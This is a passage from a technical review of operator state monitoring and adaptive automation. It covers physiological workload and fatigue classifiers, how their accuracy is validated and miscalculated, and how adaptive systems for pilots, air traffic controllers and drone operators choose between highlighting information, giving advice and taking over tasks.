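CODA needs a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state before it can take over a task without the controller's approval. But even a reliable estimate does not show whether harm would follow if the system did nothing, or whether its help would prevent that harm. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, argues that detecting a change in an operator does not answer either question or show what the change means. Each of these needs its own evidence. On this view, a system should step in only when it has a credible forecast of a particular harm and good reason to think that its response would be better than doing nothing.

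### One signal, several causes

Heart rate can rise because of threat, joy, mental effort or temperature regulation. *Toward an Understanding of the Psychological Meaning of Physiological Synchrony* (Danyluck, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain a framework published by the psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary in 1990. The framework classifies the link between a bodily signal and a mental state by its specificity (how far the signal narrows down the possible states) and its generality (how widely the link holds).

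| | Holds only in certain situations | Holds across situations |
|---|---|---|
| Signal fits several states | Outcome | Concomitant |
| Signal points to one state | Marker | Invariant |

A trigger for detecting overload needs at least a marker, a measure that indicates overload and nothing else in that particular job. Markers are usually valid only under certain conditions. For example, in one theory of stress, a person who feels equal to a challenge pumps more blood through more relaxed blood vessels, while the vessels tighten in a person who feels threatened. Researchers can interpret the pattern this way only after establishing that the person is actively engaged in the task. Danyluck and colleagues add that nobody has clearly established an invariant, a measure that would indicate the same state in every setting.

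Researchers studying workload usually make a task harder and record how the signal changes. Their experiments can show that overload raises the signal, but a trigger relies on the reverse inference, that a raised signal indicates overload. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, an article on the ethics and law of brain data, explains that reverse inference is valid only if the signal is specific to the state being inferred.

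How reliably a high signal indicates overload depends on how common overload is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a signal is high in 90% of readings from overloaded operators and in 30% of other readings, because effort, stress, fatigue and surprise can also raise it. In a laboratory session, half of 100 readings come from overloaded operators. The signal is high in 45 of those and in 15 of the rest, so a high reading means overload 75% of the time. On an ordinary shift, only ten of 100 readings might come from an overloaded operator. The same sensor would then give a high signal in nine of those and in 27 of the rest, so a high reading would mean overload only 25% of the time.

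Adding a second sensor with the same error rates helps if the two sensors' errors are independent. Both would then be high in about eight of the overloaded readings and eight of the others, raising the share of high readings that reflect overload from 25% to 50%. But if head movement or talking affects both sensors in the same way, they will agree even when they are wrong, and the share could stay at 25%. Vogl warns that such agreement may make a system more confident without adding information.

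Combining sensors can still be worthwhile. *Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring* (Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 studies that recorded brain activity and eye movements together. Using both helped to separate fatigue, workload and stress, and generally gave more accurate classifications than using either alone.

The two flight-simulator experiments described earlier suggest that overload and fatigue may not lead to the same errors, which would make a signal that responds to both less useful. Theta activity at the front of the head rose in both experiments. *Investigating mental workload-induced changes in cortical oxygenation and frontal theta activity* (Hamann and Carstengerdes, 2022) reports that the hardest level of the workload experiment reduced accuracy on the memory task to about 80% and roughly tripled the time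 participants took to react to changes in altitude. In the fatigue experiment, described in *Assessing the development of mental fatigue during simulated flights* (Hamann and Carstengerdes, 2023), participants grew steadily more tired but kept their accuracy above 97% for 90 minutes. That task was easy, which may have hidden some decline. Still, a system that treated rising theta as a warning of errors on the memory task would have raised false alarms in the fatigue experiment.

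### Why a correct estimate is not enough

The ordinary shift in the example produced 36 high readings, nine of them from an overloaded operator. Suppose three of those nine would lead to an error, and taking over a task would prevent two of those errors. A system that stepped in at every high reading would intervene 36 times to prevent two errors. If one in ten of the 33 interventions made when no error was coming confused the operator enough to cause one, the system would cause about three errors.

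A more accurate detector would reduce unnecessary interventions, but it would not show how often overload leads to an error or how often intervening prevents one. Vogl cites a 2013 comparison in which triggers based on heart rate moved tasks more often than triggers based on performance, and points out that intervening more often is not necessarily better.

### Six layers and their tests

Vogl proposes a system with six layers, each of which has to pass a test before its results can influence what the machine does:

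1. Sensing. The system collects data on the operator, the task and the automation. The test is whether the data cover what the system has to predict. To forecast slow radio replies, for instance, it must record when each call came in and when the pilot answered, however many brain sensors it has.
2. Signal quality. The system checks for noise, gaps and signals that are out of step with one another. The test is whether the remaining data are reliable enough for their purpose. A reading that software has repaired should not automatically count for as much as a clean one.
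3. Baseline and context. The system compares the readings with the operator's usual responses, the current task and recent history. The test is whether these are suitable comparisons. A baseline from a calm morning may not suit a night flight, but one that updates continuously may absorb the operator's growing fatigue until it looks normal.
4. State inference. The system considers possible explanations, such as fatigue or extra effort. The test is whether the data can distinguish between them and whether the distinction is useful. A classifier does not pass merely by reproducing an experimenter's labels of "low" and "high" load.
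5. Forecasting. The system estimates the chance of a defined event within a set time. The test is whether the forecast is accurate, concerns something important and comes early enough to be useful. It should also be calibrated, so that events with a forecast probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time.
6. Policy. The system chooses from actions that its designers have approved in advance, including no action. The test is whether the evidence supports the chosen action over the alternatives. The policy also needs rules for when help ends and how the operator can override it.

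The system records any doubts in one layer and accounts for them in later layers. If it has to discard the brain signal, for example, it can continue only if designers have shown that its forecasts still work without that signal. Actions that take more control away from the operator need stronger evidence. Vogl sets no numerical pass marks because the right ones depend on the job. This makes the scheme flexible, but a designer could set the marks so low that every test is a formality, or so high that the system never acts.

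The policy layer may correctly choose to do nothing, either because the risk is low or because it is high but no available action is likely to reduce it. A missing forecast is different because it provides no evidence that the operator is safe. Designers therefore need to decide beforehand what the system will do when it cannot make a credible forecast. It might warn the operator that monitoring is reduced, or offer only a few well-tested kinds of help.

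### Forecasting an event without naming a state

A system can skip the fourth layer and forecast an event directly from the operator's signals, behaviour and circumstances. Vogl calls this the "construct-light" route because it does not use psychological constructs such as workload and fatigue. Such a system has to pass the same forecasting test as one that identifies the operator's state.

Some brain research suggests that such forecasts may be possible. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, a review of head-worn sensors, describes one laboratory study in which alpha activity rose about ten seconds before people missed a target, and another in which it rose up to 20 seconds before errors. A system might use such a rise to forecast a miss without determining whether the person was tired, bored or daydreaming. Designers would need to know how often alpha rises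 when no miss follows. Ten seconds is long enough to hold back a message, but the controllers who reviewed CODA wanted at least that long just to veto a transfer.

In automated driving, a useful forecast might be how long a driver will need to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of research on handovers, notes that a car needs this prediction in real time to adjust how early it warns each driver. If the forecast is eight seconds, the car can time its warning accordingly, whether the driver is drowsy or reading a message.

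Forecasts that leave out the operator's state can also be poor. *Highly automated driving* tried to predict whether drivers would take over successfully, using tests of their attention and other mental abilities. The best model was right 70.8% of the time but identified only 60.4% of the drivers who failed, the group that most needed help. The tests measured lasting abilities rather than the driver's condition at the time, and the researchers suggest adding data on where drivers look just before the takeover request.

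Designers also have to forecast the right event. *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (2024) presents a model that predicts aborted landings at New York's JFK airport. But an aborted landing is a precaution, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in one. A system that used this forecast to decide when crews needed help could overlook the other 97%, in which crews continue approaches they should probably abandon.

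Estimating a state first can also produce useful forecasts. *Signals of Success and Struggle* (2026) cites work that converted physiological signals into workload estimates and used them to forecast accuracy and efficiency in supervisory control up to several minutes ahead. Vogl does not assume either approach is better and wants researchers to compare them on the same events.

### An instrument approach

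Vogl illustrates the six layers with a hypothetical pilot flying an approach by hand in a simulator. The pilot is about to meet the localizer, a radio beam that marks the centreline of the runway. The event to forecast is a sideways deviation beyond a set tolerance during the 30 seconds around that moment. The example assumes that earlier studies have validated the sensors, the forecast and the possible responses.

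About a minute beforehand, the pilot's head movements spoil the brain signal. The system discards the affected data and continues with the other sensors, a combination its designers have tested. The pilot is more physiologically aroused than usual, but this is normal for an approach, and the flying and radio replies are good. The system cannot distinguish productive engagement from extra effort to keep up, so it does not name a state. It forecasts a low risk of deviation and changes nothing.

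The pilot's gaze then narrows to fewer instruments. Radio replies slow, the aircraft begins to drift sideways and the control movements become more variable. The brain signal has recovered, but the system still cannot distinguish fatigue from high workload or extra effort. Its direct forecast of risk now exceeds the agreed level.

In response, the system delays a routine status reminder that is due to appear on the pilot's electronic flight bag, a tablet-like device for documents and calculations, just as the aircraft meets the beam. The reminder appears once the flying has been steady for long enough. The system leaves all critical alerts in place, does not alter the guidance on the pilot's display and does not take control of the aircraft, because a forecast of deviation does not show that any of those changes would help. Vogl adds that the recovery would not prove that the delay had worked,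 since the pilot might have corrected the drift anyway.

The example shows how a system can limit its response to what the evidence supports, but it makes a weak case for monitoring the pilot. A fixed rule could hold back routine reminders whenever an aircraft intercepts the localizer, without any sensors on the pilot. By the time the forecast changes, the drift and the slow replies are also visible in the aircraft's data, so a performance trigger might have worked as well. Physiological signals would be worth using if they gave an earlier warning than these data, or if the response had drawbacks that ruled out using it on every approach.

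### Why the name of the state may still matter

The best argument for identifying the operator's state is that two operators may face the same risk for opposite reasons. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) distinguishes fatigue caused by monotony, by long periods of demanding work, and by the need for sleep. If a system forecasts that a driver will miss a hazard in the next minute, taking over more of the driving might relieve an overloaded driver but make a bored one even less attentive.

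*A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* extends this argument by matching countermeasures to different states. People whose minds wander have low engagement and low arousal, while people who give up on a task that is too hard have low engagement but high arousal. Others persist with a plan that is no longer working. Removing information from the screen for about a fifth of a second can break that fixation. An entertaining extra task has helped drivers stay engaged on long drives, but an extra task could make matters worse for someone who has given up.

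Vogl accepts that a state estimate could be useful for choosing a response even if it does not improve the forecast. But that choice depends on telling apart states that produce similar signals. Alpha activity should help, since it normally falls with workload and rises with fatigue. It rose in Hamann and Carstengerdes's fatigue experiment, mostly during the first 45 minutes, but did not change significantly in their workload experiment, perhaps because participants kept switching between tasks.

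Context can sometimes resolve the ambiguity, for example after hours of uneventful flight. Without such clues, a system could choose a response that is reasonably safe in either case, such as holding back a routine message, and leave the division of tasks unchanged.

### How researchers could test the design

The architecture Vogl proposes is conceptual and untested. It contains no new sensor, classifier or rule for adapting automation. Vogl's central claim is that explicit tests between the layers, with uncertainty carried forward, lead to better decisions.

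To check this, Vogl proposes comparing two versions of a system, one with the tests and one without. As far as practicable, both would have the same data, predictive models and possible responses. Researchers would then create problems such as missing sensors, noisy signals, unsuitable baselines and unfamiliar tasks. They would measure how often each version was overconfident, intervened without good reason or held back unnecessarily, and how much time the tests added. Separate trials would compare the system's help with fixed automation, other policies and deliberate restraint. Vogl says that if the tests do not improve the results, the extra complexity is not justified.

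Researchers would need to count the forecasts that a system withholds as well as those it gets wrong. A system that made forecasts only in easy conditions could look very accurate while giving no forecasts when the operator was in trouble. Researchers would also need some periods in which the system made forecasts but did not act on them. Otherwise, if it forecast a deviation, delayed a reminder and no deviation followed, they could not tell whether the delay had prevented the deviation or the forecast had been wrong.

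Validating a forecast of harm takes more data when the harm is rare. If a serious deviation occurred on one approach in 1,000, researchers would need about 50,000 approaches to observe 50 deviations. They could produce deviations more often by giving pilots harder approaches in a simulator, but they would then have to check that the forecast probabilities were still correct at the much lower rate found in real flights.

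## Whether the estimate holds for a new person, another day and real work

A system that forecasts harm from an operator's signals will have to work for people, on days and in situations that its training data did not include. Most published accuracy figures come from easier conditions, in which researchers trained and tested a classifier on the same people, often in a single session.

Researchers can train a classifier on data from one person or from a group. An individual model can fit a particular operator's responses, such as pupils that barely widen under load while the heart speeds up, but every new operator must first supply training data from both easy and hard work. A group model could work for a new operator immediately if their body responds much like those of the people in the group. It should therefore be tested on people whose data was not used to train it. An individual model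 should be tested on a later session from the same person, because that is when the system would use it.

### How a random split can inflate accuracy

The body changes slowly compared with how often a system takes readings. Suppose a classifier gets one reading a second, and researchers pick 75% of the seconds at random for training. For any test second, the chance that at least one of the two seconds next to it is in the training data is:

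1 − 0.25² = 94%

Neighbouring readings are nearly identical and almost always have the same label, so the classifier can score well by matching each test reading to its neighbour, even if it has learned nothing general about workload. A live system has no labelled readings from a second earlier or later to match against.

In *Mental workload assessment using deep learning models from EEG Signals*, Kingphai and Moshfeghi reviewed studies of this kind and found that shuffling the data before splitting them into training and test sets inflates accuracy. They recommend training on earlier data and testing on later data, or holding out a whole session for testing.

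### The drone-swarm classifiers

*Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data* reports results for individual and group models. It had usable data from 17 of its 22 participants because sensors failed for the other five. The classifiers used only pupil diameter and heart-rate variability. Their labels came from the group's measure of task difficulty, so they learned to recognise difficult periods rather than operators who were about to fail.

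The most accurate method was the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. The researchers trained the group model on data from 13 people and tested it on the other four. It was right 83% of the time with two classes and 61% with three. Individual models, each trained on 75% of one person's data and tested on the rest, averaged 91% with two classes and 78% with three. Their accuracy with three classes ranged from 58% to 100%.

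These averages hide large differences between classes. The table shows how often each type of group model recognised each of the three levels:

| Method | Overall | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 61% | 55% | 13% | 100% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 58% | 89% | 49% | 74% |
| Nearest neighbour (copies the label of the most similar training reading) | 49% | 76% | 47% | 46% |

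The medium level matters most for early warning because demand usually passes through it before reaching the high level. The support vector machine had the highest overall accuracy but missed 87% of medium cases, so a designer choosing by overall accuracy would have picked the method least able to give early warning.

The two-class figure of 83% is also less impressive than it looks. The model recognised 95% of high cases but only 54% of low ones. For these figures to average 83%, about 70% of the test data must have been high, so a program that always answered "high" would have scored about 70%. (The paper's random-forest figures do not fit this share, so it is only approximate.)

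The gap between the group and individual models does not show how much training a model on one person helps, because the researchers tested the two kinds of model on different data. They tested the group model on four new people, but each individual model on more data from the same 25-minute session. The paper does not specify whether they chose the individual test data at random. If they did, the test was very easy, because each value of heart-rate variability covered the last 300 heartbeats, or about four minutes, so a test value would share almost all of its beats with training values from neighbouring seconds. The other methods' results are mixed evidence of this. Nearest neighbour rose from 49% for the group to 74% for individuals, as it would if the test data contained near-copies of the training data, but random forests fell from 58% to 44%.

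Difficulty also rose in the same order for everyone, from a quiet start to a hard final phase, so a classifier could have learned to detect time spent on the task instead of its difficulty. The slow bodily adjustments that Stuiver and Mulder measured would make this easier.

The researchers also compared the three levels with participants' own workload ratings and found a moderate rank correlation of 0.42. But the comparison used 326 ratings, and 17 people answering every 90 seconds for 25 minutes could have given at most 289. The comparison therefore seems to include people without usable sensor data, in which case it tested the difficulty labels rather than the classifier.

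### Ten levels of demand in a US Army study

Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge (2025), in *One size does not fit all*, tried to distinguish many more levels. They collected seven to eleven hours of heart and pupil data from each of three people, including members of the research team, during simulated flight tasks. Each five-minute trial had one of ten demand levels and ended with a workload rating from one to seven. The classifiers estimated the demand level and the rating from windows of about 12 seconds.

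Models trained on one person identified the correct demand level, out of ten, 55–56% of the time, compared with 47% for a model trained on all three people and about 10% for guessing. For the workload ratings, the individual models scored 61–65% and the combined model 51%. The researchers conclude that individual models are worth the extra effort where safety justifies it.

The researchers set aside 20% of the windows for testing but do not report keeping all windows from a trial in the same set. The windows seem to have overlapped, with a new one starting about every two and a half seconds. If windows from one trial went into both the training and test sets, the classifier could have succeeded by recognising the trial.

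The errors suggest that this may have happened. A classifier that estimates demand from bodily signals should confuse level 5 with levels 4 and 6 more often than with level 1. The combined model labelled 44% of level 5 windows correctly, 30% as level 1 and only 6% as level 4 or 6. Across all ten levels, about 17% of its errors were off by one level, which is roughly what random errors would produce. The ratings look more credible, since about 60% of the errors were off by one point.

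A simpler version of the model classified ratings as low or high (five or more). It was right for 80% of the windows, but always answering "low" would have been right for 71%, and the model recognised only 44% of the high windows. The combined model that estimated exact ratings recognised about 40% of windows rated six, which the scale defines as extremely busy, with non-essential tasks postponed. Postponing such tasks is an early sign of strain in Hockey's theory.

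### Predicting what the operator knows

The 31 participants in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* wore six kinds of sensor during a 24-minute simulated flight. The researchers paused the simulation 12 times, blanked the displays and asked 18 yes-or-no questions about what was happening and what would happen next. They then tried to predict participants' scores from the sensor signals.

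The measure of success was *Q*², the share of the variation in unseen scores that a model predicts. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model does no better than guessing the average score. The main model's *Q*² was 0.36 for overall awareness, 0.26 for projecting what would happen next, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. Combining a separate prediction from each sensor raised *Q*² to 0.41 for overall awareness and 0.29 for comprehension.

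The researchers also shuffled the scores 50 times, so that they no longer matched the signals, and built new models from each shuffled set. All of these did worse than the real models, which is good evidence that the signals contain some information about awareness.

But every participant appeared in both the training and the test data, so a model could have partly learned which people tend to score well. Each score was also an average over three trials, so neighbouring scores had two trials in common. Shuffling breaks both links, so the comparison does not show how much they helped the model. The researchers caution that, for real-time use, the information "may not yet be useful at an engineering level".

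### From one day to the next

Wilson and Russell's 2003 network was right more than 80% of the time, but it was trained and tested on data from the same day. They and three Air Force colleagues later tested whether such a classifier would still work on another day (Christensen, Estepp and colleagues, 2013, *The Effects of Day-to-Day Variability of Physiological Data on Operator Functional State*). They recorded eight people on five days spread over a month. The participants had already practised simulated flight tasks for about three hours, until their performance stopped improving. Each day, they did three sessions with five minutes at each level of difficulty. The classifiers had to distinguish the easy periods from the difficult ones using signals from the brain, eyes and heart.

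When the training and test data came from the same day, the classifiers were right about 99% of the time. On a different day, the best result was 83%, from a neural network trained on the other four days, although the participants were performing just as well as before.

The 99% figure is probably too high. Each 40-second window shared 35 seconds with the next, and the researchers chose the test windows at random, so the test data overlapped with the training data. When they separated the two by time instead, accuracy fell over minutes and further after about an hour. It was not much lower after a day, and waiting two weeks made no significant difference. A classifier could therefore lose much of its accuracy during a single shift.

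Some signals even reversed between days. In one participant, a feature was higher during difficult work than during easy work on the first day, but lower on the second. A system that relied on this feature would have offered help during the easy periods on the second day. Training on data from several days should make a classifier give more weight to stable features.

The 83% was also reached using information a live system would not have had in time. Before testing, the researchers rescaled each set of test data using its own average and spread, which are known only once the session ends. Christensen and colleagues still consider 83% accurate enough to be useful.

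### New people, new tasks and working professionals

Das, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction for Cognitive Workload Adaptive*, reviewed 75 studies published since 2015, of which 57 reported accuracy. In 44 of these, researchers tested the workload classifier on people whose data had helped train it, and accuracy averaged 85.6%. The other 13 tested it on new people, and accuracy averaged 80.3%. Accuracy was above 90% in 38% of the 44 studies and 8% of the 13.

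The difference of about five percentage points probably understates the problem, because the two groups of studies used different tasks and sensors. One of the highest scores for new people, nearly 99%, came from ten men doing a simple memory task. The drop can be much larger within a single study. The drone-swarm paper cites a 2012 study by Wang and colleagues in which a neural network distinguished three levels of workload from brain signals with 80% accuracy when trained separately for each person, and 58% when trained on all participants.

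Changing the task may reduce accuracy more than changing the person. Das and colleagues describe a 2018 study whose classifier was right 95% of the time at a familiar level of difficulty. Its accuracy fell to 72% at a different level and to 54% on a different task. An operator's job contains many tasks, and researchers cannot record training data for all of them.

Few of these studies involved people who do the job for a living. In *Operator state monitoring for workload prediction and management*, five experimental test pilots from the US Army flew simulated medical evacuations in poor visibility. The mission was realistic, but five pilots are too few to show how well a model would work for pilots in general.

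Heart-rate variability is a familiar signal, but it hardly changed in a larger simulation in which professionals reported greater mental effort. *Competent, Not Necessarily Confident* (Hagl, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 air traffic controllers in Maastricht. Each worked five runs of about 40 minutes, two on airspace sectors for which they were qualified and three on sectors for which they were not. On the unfamiliar sectors that a planning tool had classified as unsuitable for them, their average agreement that they had to make a great mental effort rose from 2.8 to 4.1 on a six-point scale. They also rated their situation awareness lower on these sectors.

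The researchers measured stress by heart-rate variability, and they interpret this result as stress staying within acceptable limits. The controllers may also have rated themselves lower because they lacked confidence. But the drone-swarm classifiers used heart-rate variability as one of their two signals, and a workload trigger that relied on it would probably have missed the extra effort these controllers reported.

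All of this work took place in laboratories or simulators. A strong test would be to train a model, fix its settings and then run it on operators who were not in the training data, during ordinary shifts with their usual talking, movement and interruptions. Das and colleagues list the scarcity of such tests as one obstacle to using these systems. Only 11 of the 75 studies they reviewed made any estimates in real time.

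### What 90% accuracy means when overload is rare

In the earlier example of an ordinary shift, one reading in ten came from an overloaded operator. Suppose instead that overload is rarer and the classifier better. It checks an operator once a minute for 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours of work, and the operator is truly overloaded in 20 of those minutes. Its sensitivity, the share of overloads it detects, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of other minutes it correctly leaves alone, is also 90%. Then:

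- correct triggers = 0.9 × 20 = 18
- false triggers = 0.1 × 980 = 98

Only 18 of the 116 triggers (16%) would be correct, and the operator would get unneeded help about once every ten minutes. The system would be 90% accurate overall. A system that never triggered would be 98% accurate, because it would be wrong only in the 20 overloaded minutes.

The table repeats the calculation with higher specificity and with two of the models described above. It simplifies by treating the models' "high" class as overload.

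| Classifier | Overloads detected (of 20) | False triggers | Triggers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| Drone-swarm group model, two classes | 19 | 451 | 4% |
| US Army model, low and high ratings | 9 | 47 | 16% |

The drone-swarm model would detect nearly every overload but would also act in almost half of the minutes without overload. The Army model would raise far fewer false alarms but miss more than half of the overloads. Their published accuracies, 83% and 80%, do not show this difference. Designers need to know how many false triggers per hour and how many missed overloads to expect at the actual job's rate of overload.

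Raising the threshold for action usually reduces false triggers but misses more overloads. Requiring several high readings in a row helps much less if the errors have a lasting cause, such as a badly fitted sensor.

### Calibrating to the individual

Calibration adjusts the system to each operator. The simplest method records a baseline and measures how far each later reading departs from it:

adjusted reading = (reading − personal average) / personal standard deviation

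The standard deviation measures how much that person's readings normally vary. An adjusted reading of 2 is therefore equally unusual for everyone, even if their normal heart rates differ greatly.

Among the 17 Maastricht controllers, about 87% of the variation in heart-rate variability came from lasting differences between people, and the rest came from differences between runs by the same person. A single threshold for all of them would mostly have identified certain controllers rather than demanding situations.

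A baseline does not help when a signal reverses from one day to the next, because the system needs to relearn which signals indicate high load. Christensen and colleagues tried retraining their neural network with a little data from the new day. Adding two and a half minutes of easy work and two and a half of difficult work significantly improved its accuracy a few minutes later. The improvement after about an hour was less certain, and there was no significant benefit the following day. Operators would therefore have to recalibrate the system daily, and perhaps more than once in an eight-hour shift. In a real job, they would also need a safe way to produce five minutes of suitable data, since nobody can arrange difficult air traffic just for calibration. An artificial task would be safer, but a classifier trained on it might not work on the real one.

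Continuous updating avoids these interruptions, but it can hide fatigue. Suppose a fatigue signal starts at 50 and rises by 0.1 a minute as an operator tires, and the system acts when the signal is 5 above the baseline. With a baseline fixed at 50, it acts after 50 minutes. If the baseline is instead the average of the last 30 minutes, it rises with the signal and stays only 1.5 below it. After two hours, the signal has reached 62 and the baseline 60.5, so the gap is still too small for the system to act. As long as the change was gradual, the system would not act however tired the operator became.

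A system with a fixed baseline would detect this kind of fatigue, but it could also mistake a drying electrode or the body's normal adjustment to a long session for a change in the operator's state. A system could keep both baselines, using the moving one to detect sudden changes and the fixed one to detect slow decline. An operator who arrived short of sleep could still look normal against both. To detect this, the system would have to compare the operator's signals with those from their rested days, and day-to-day changes in the signals make that comparison unreliable.

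## What should change, the information shown or the division of tasks

How accurate an estimate of operator state must be depends on what the system does with it. In the earlier example of rare overload, a classifier that was right 90% of the time triggered help 116 times in about 17 hours, and 98 of those triggers were false. If the help were only a flashing icon, the operator would see 98 unnecessary flashes, but if the system took over a task each time, the operator could lose track of that task 98 times for no benefit.

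*Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data* distinguishes two ways to adapt a system: changing the dialogue between person and machine, or changing who does what. Suppose a drone operator has not read a message that gives the position of a hostile vehicle. In order of how much control moves to the machine, the system could:

1. Highlight the message by making it flash.
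2. Reveal more of its own workings, for example by showing which drones are free and where it expects each to be in two minutes.
3. Advise the operator to send a particular drone.
4. Take over the task of reading messages and sending drones to the positions they give.
5. Take over the whole search and leave the operator to watch.

This order doesn't match how much work each countermeasure saves. Highlighting, explanation and advice leave the operator in control but give them something extra to notice, read or judge. Automating a task relieves the operator more, but the operator may lose track of it. The countermeasures that do the least harm when the operator's state is misjudged may also be the least useful when the operator does need help.

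Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, suggests matching the robot's response to the person's state. A robot that detects overload might recommend doing more of the work itself, while one that detects frustration might ask whether the person needs help. If it detects fatigue, it might give a warning, or take control if the person's condition makes the situation unsafe.

### What a transparent display shows

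Transparency is how far an interface lets the operator understand what the machine is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, turned this idea into three levels of information:

- Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. A display might show that drone 4 is heading north to inspect a vehicle.
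- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it has considered. Drone 4 is going because it is the closest drone with enough fuel.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and any uncertainty. Drone 4 should arrive in two minutes, with an 80% chance of finding the vehicle.

The levels follow the three parts of situation awareness, but an operator does not always need every level. Chen and colleagues give the example of an urgent decision, when the operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome and can get the explanation later.

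Designers do not all divide the information into the same levels. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) also has three levels but places planned actions at the third, whereas Chen and colleagues place proposed actions at the first. A specification that requires only "level 1 transparency" could therefore lead to a display that doesn't show what the machine is about to do.

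More transparency should sometimes reduce trust. An operator who learns that a drone's camera often misses vehicles under trees should trust it less over a forest. Chen and colleagues want operators to accept the machine's correct suggestions and override its wrong ones, so a transparent display can succeed by making people use the automation less.

A machine can also show the operator what it has inferred about them. Lyons calls this "robot-of-human" transparency, which includes the machine's estimate of the person's state and its representation of who is responsible for each task. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* extends the three-level model to transparency in both directions.

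Showing the estimate lets the operator correct it. If a display attributes "high workload" to four unread messages, an operator who has postponed them on purpose can dismiss the warning. A bare score of 4 out of 5 would be much harder to check. The estimate can also explain why a task has just moved, although reading the explanation takes attention that an overloaded operator may not have.

### When more information relieves the operator

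Extra information saves effort when it replaces work the operator would otherwise have to do. An operator who can see where each drone will be in two minutes doesn't have to calculate it from speed and heading. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise as a display shows more information, but suggest that calculating projections for the operator can offset part of the increase. Combining related information in one graphic may also help.

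Information adds to the operator's workload when they must still work out what to do with it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), people examined additional information more closely when the system gave no recommendation, but the information improved their performance only when it came with one. A list of every drone's fuel, speed and sensor status could therefore keep an overloaded operator busy without helping them choose a drone.

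Designers can also explain the machine before the work begins. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave participants a simplified ship-navigation task with an imperfect decision aid, and told them which features of the situation the aid used. Participants followed its recommendations more often and performed better. An explanation given beforehand takes no attention during the busiest moments, but it cannot explain why the machine made a particular choice in a new situation.

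The sense a cue relies on also matters. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* compared visual cues with haptic (touch-based) cues and with both together. Haptic cues, alone or with visual cues, improved supervisors' overall situation awareness without increasing their workload. This suggests that a vibration may be better than another flashing icon for alerting an operator whose eyes are already busy.

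The same experiment gives a reason to consider changing the display before reassigning a task. Participants reported lower situation awareness and higher workload when supervising aerial vehicles than when supervising ground vehicles. The difference came from greater demands and poorer understanding, not from having less attention available. Showing the situation more clearly might help such operators, whereas taking over one of their tasks could leave them understanding even less.

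### Advice and offers to take over

Advice goes further than explanation because the machine selects an action, though the operator still decides whether to follow it. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) tested software that recommended an operator's next action in a search-and-rescue task. Operators followed most of the recommendations and believed they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with the software and 6.83 without it.

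This is weak evidence that they could manage more. The figures are participants' beliefs, and the difference was significant only in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.039), which assumes that advice cannot lower the number. A two-sided test would give *p* of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A machine can also advise the operator to hand over a task. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements in a simulated fighter mission. Participants flew without help, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI system that offered to take over the aircraft's altitude and heading and fly to the next goal. They could accept or reject each offer.

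| | No help | Autopilot | Offers to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| Workload rating (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

The pattern is encouraging, but the study was a small pilot. All of the published averages fit eight flights per condition, which would mean only four participants, since each flew every condition twice. The order of the flights may also have favored the offers. The listed order was autopilot, offers, autopilot, offers, so if everyone followed it, participants had more practice each time they received offers than on the autopilot flight before. The AI system also did more than the autopilot, so its advantage may have come from the extra automation rather than the timing of its offers.

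### A drone experiment with two stages of help

Alexandre Kostenko and Rauffet tested a system that combined highlighting with taking over tasks, triggered by their five-level workload index. They repeated their 20-minute drone-swarm scenario with 24 participants and compared the results with those of the 22 earlier participants, who had received no help.

At level 4, the system only drew attention to work that the participant had neglected. Messages less than two minutes old and search zones with no drones flashed until someone dealt with them. The researchers chose these aids because busy operators tended to concentrate on vehicles and neglect other tasks.

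At level 5, the highlighting continued and the system added three kinds of automation:

- Analysis. The system read neglected messages and marked the positions they gave with a red cross on the map.
- Decision. It treated every empty zone as useful and chose to send drones there. Normally, the operator would decide whether to keep the zone or delete it.
- Action. It moved the drones into the empty zones and carried out the inspection needed to lock on to a vehicle.

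Participants with these aids handled messages better, detected a larger share of the vehicles and complied more closely with the prescribed strategies. They also spent less time at level 4. But they were not significantly better at neutralising vehicles, and their time at level 5 did not change significantly.

Rauffet explains that searching creates work, because operators must inspect and neutralise every vehicle they find. Average workload did not fall, so he interprets the result as greater efficiency. This is plausible, but it also means that the help could keep its own trigger active, because an operator who finds more vehicles with it becomes busier.

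The level 4 aids also work against the operator's own way of coping. Someone who ignores messages to concentrate on vehicles is saving effort, and a flashing message encourages them to return to the messages. This is useful if they have forgotten something important, but if they have sensibly chosen to put the vehicles first, it adds work just when the system has classified them as overloaded.

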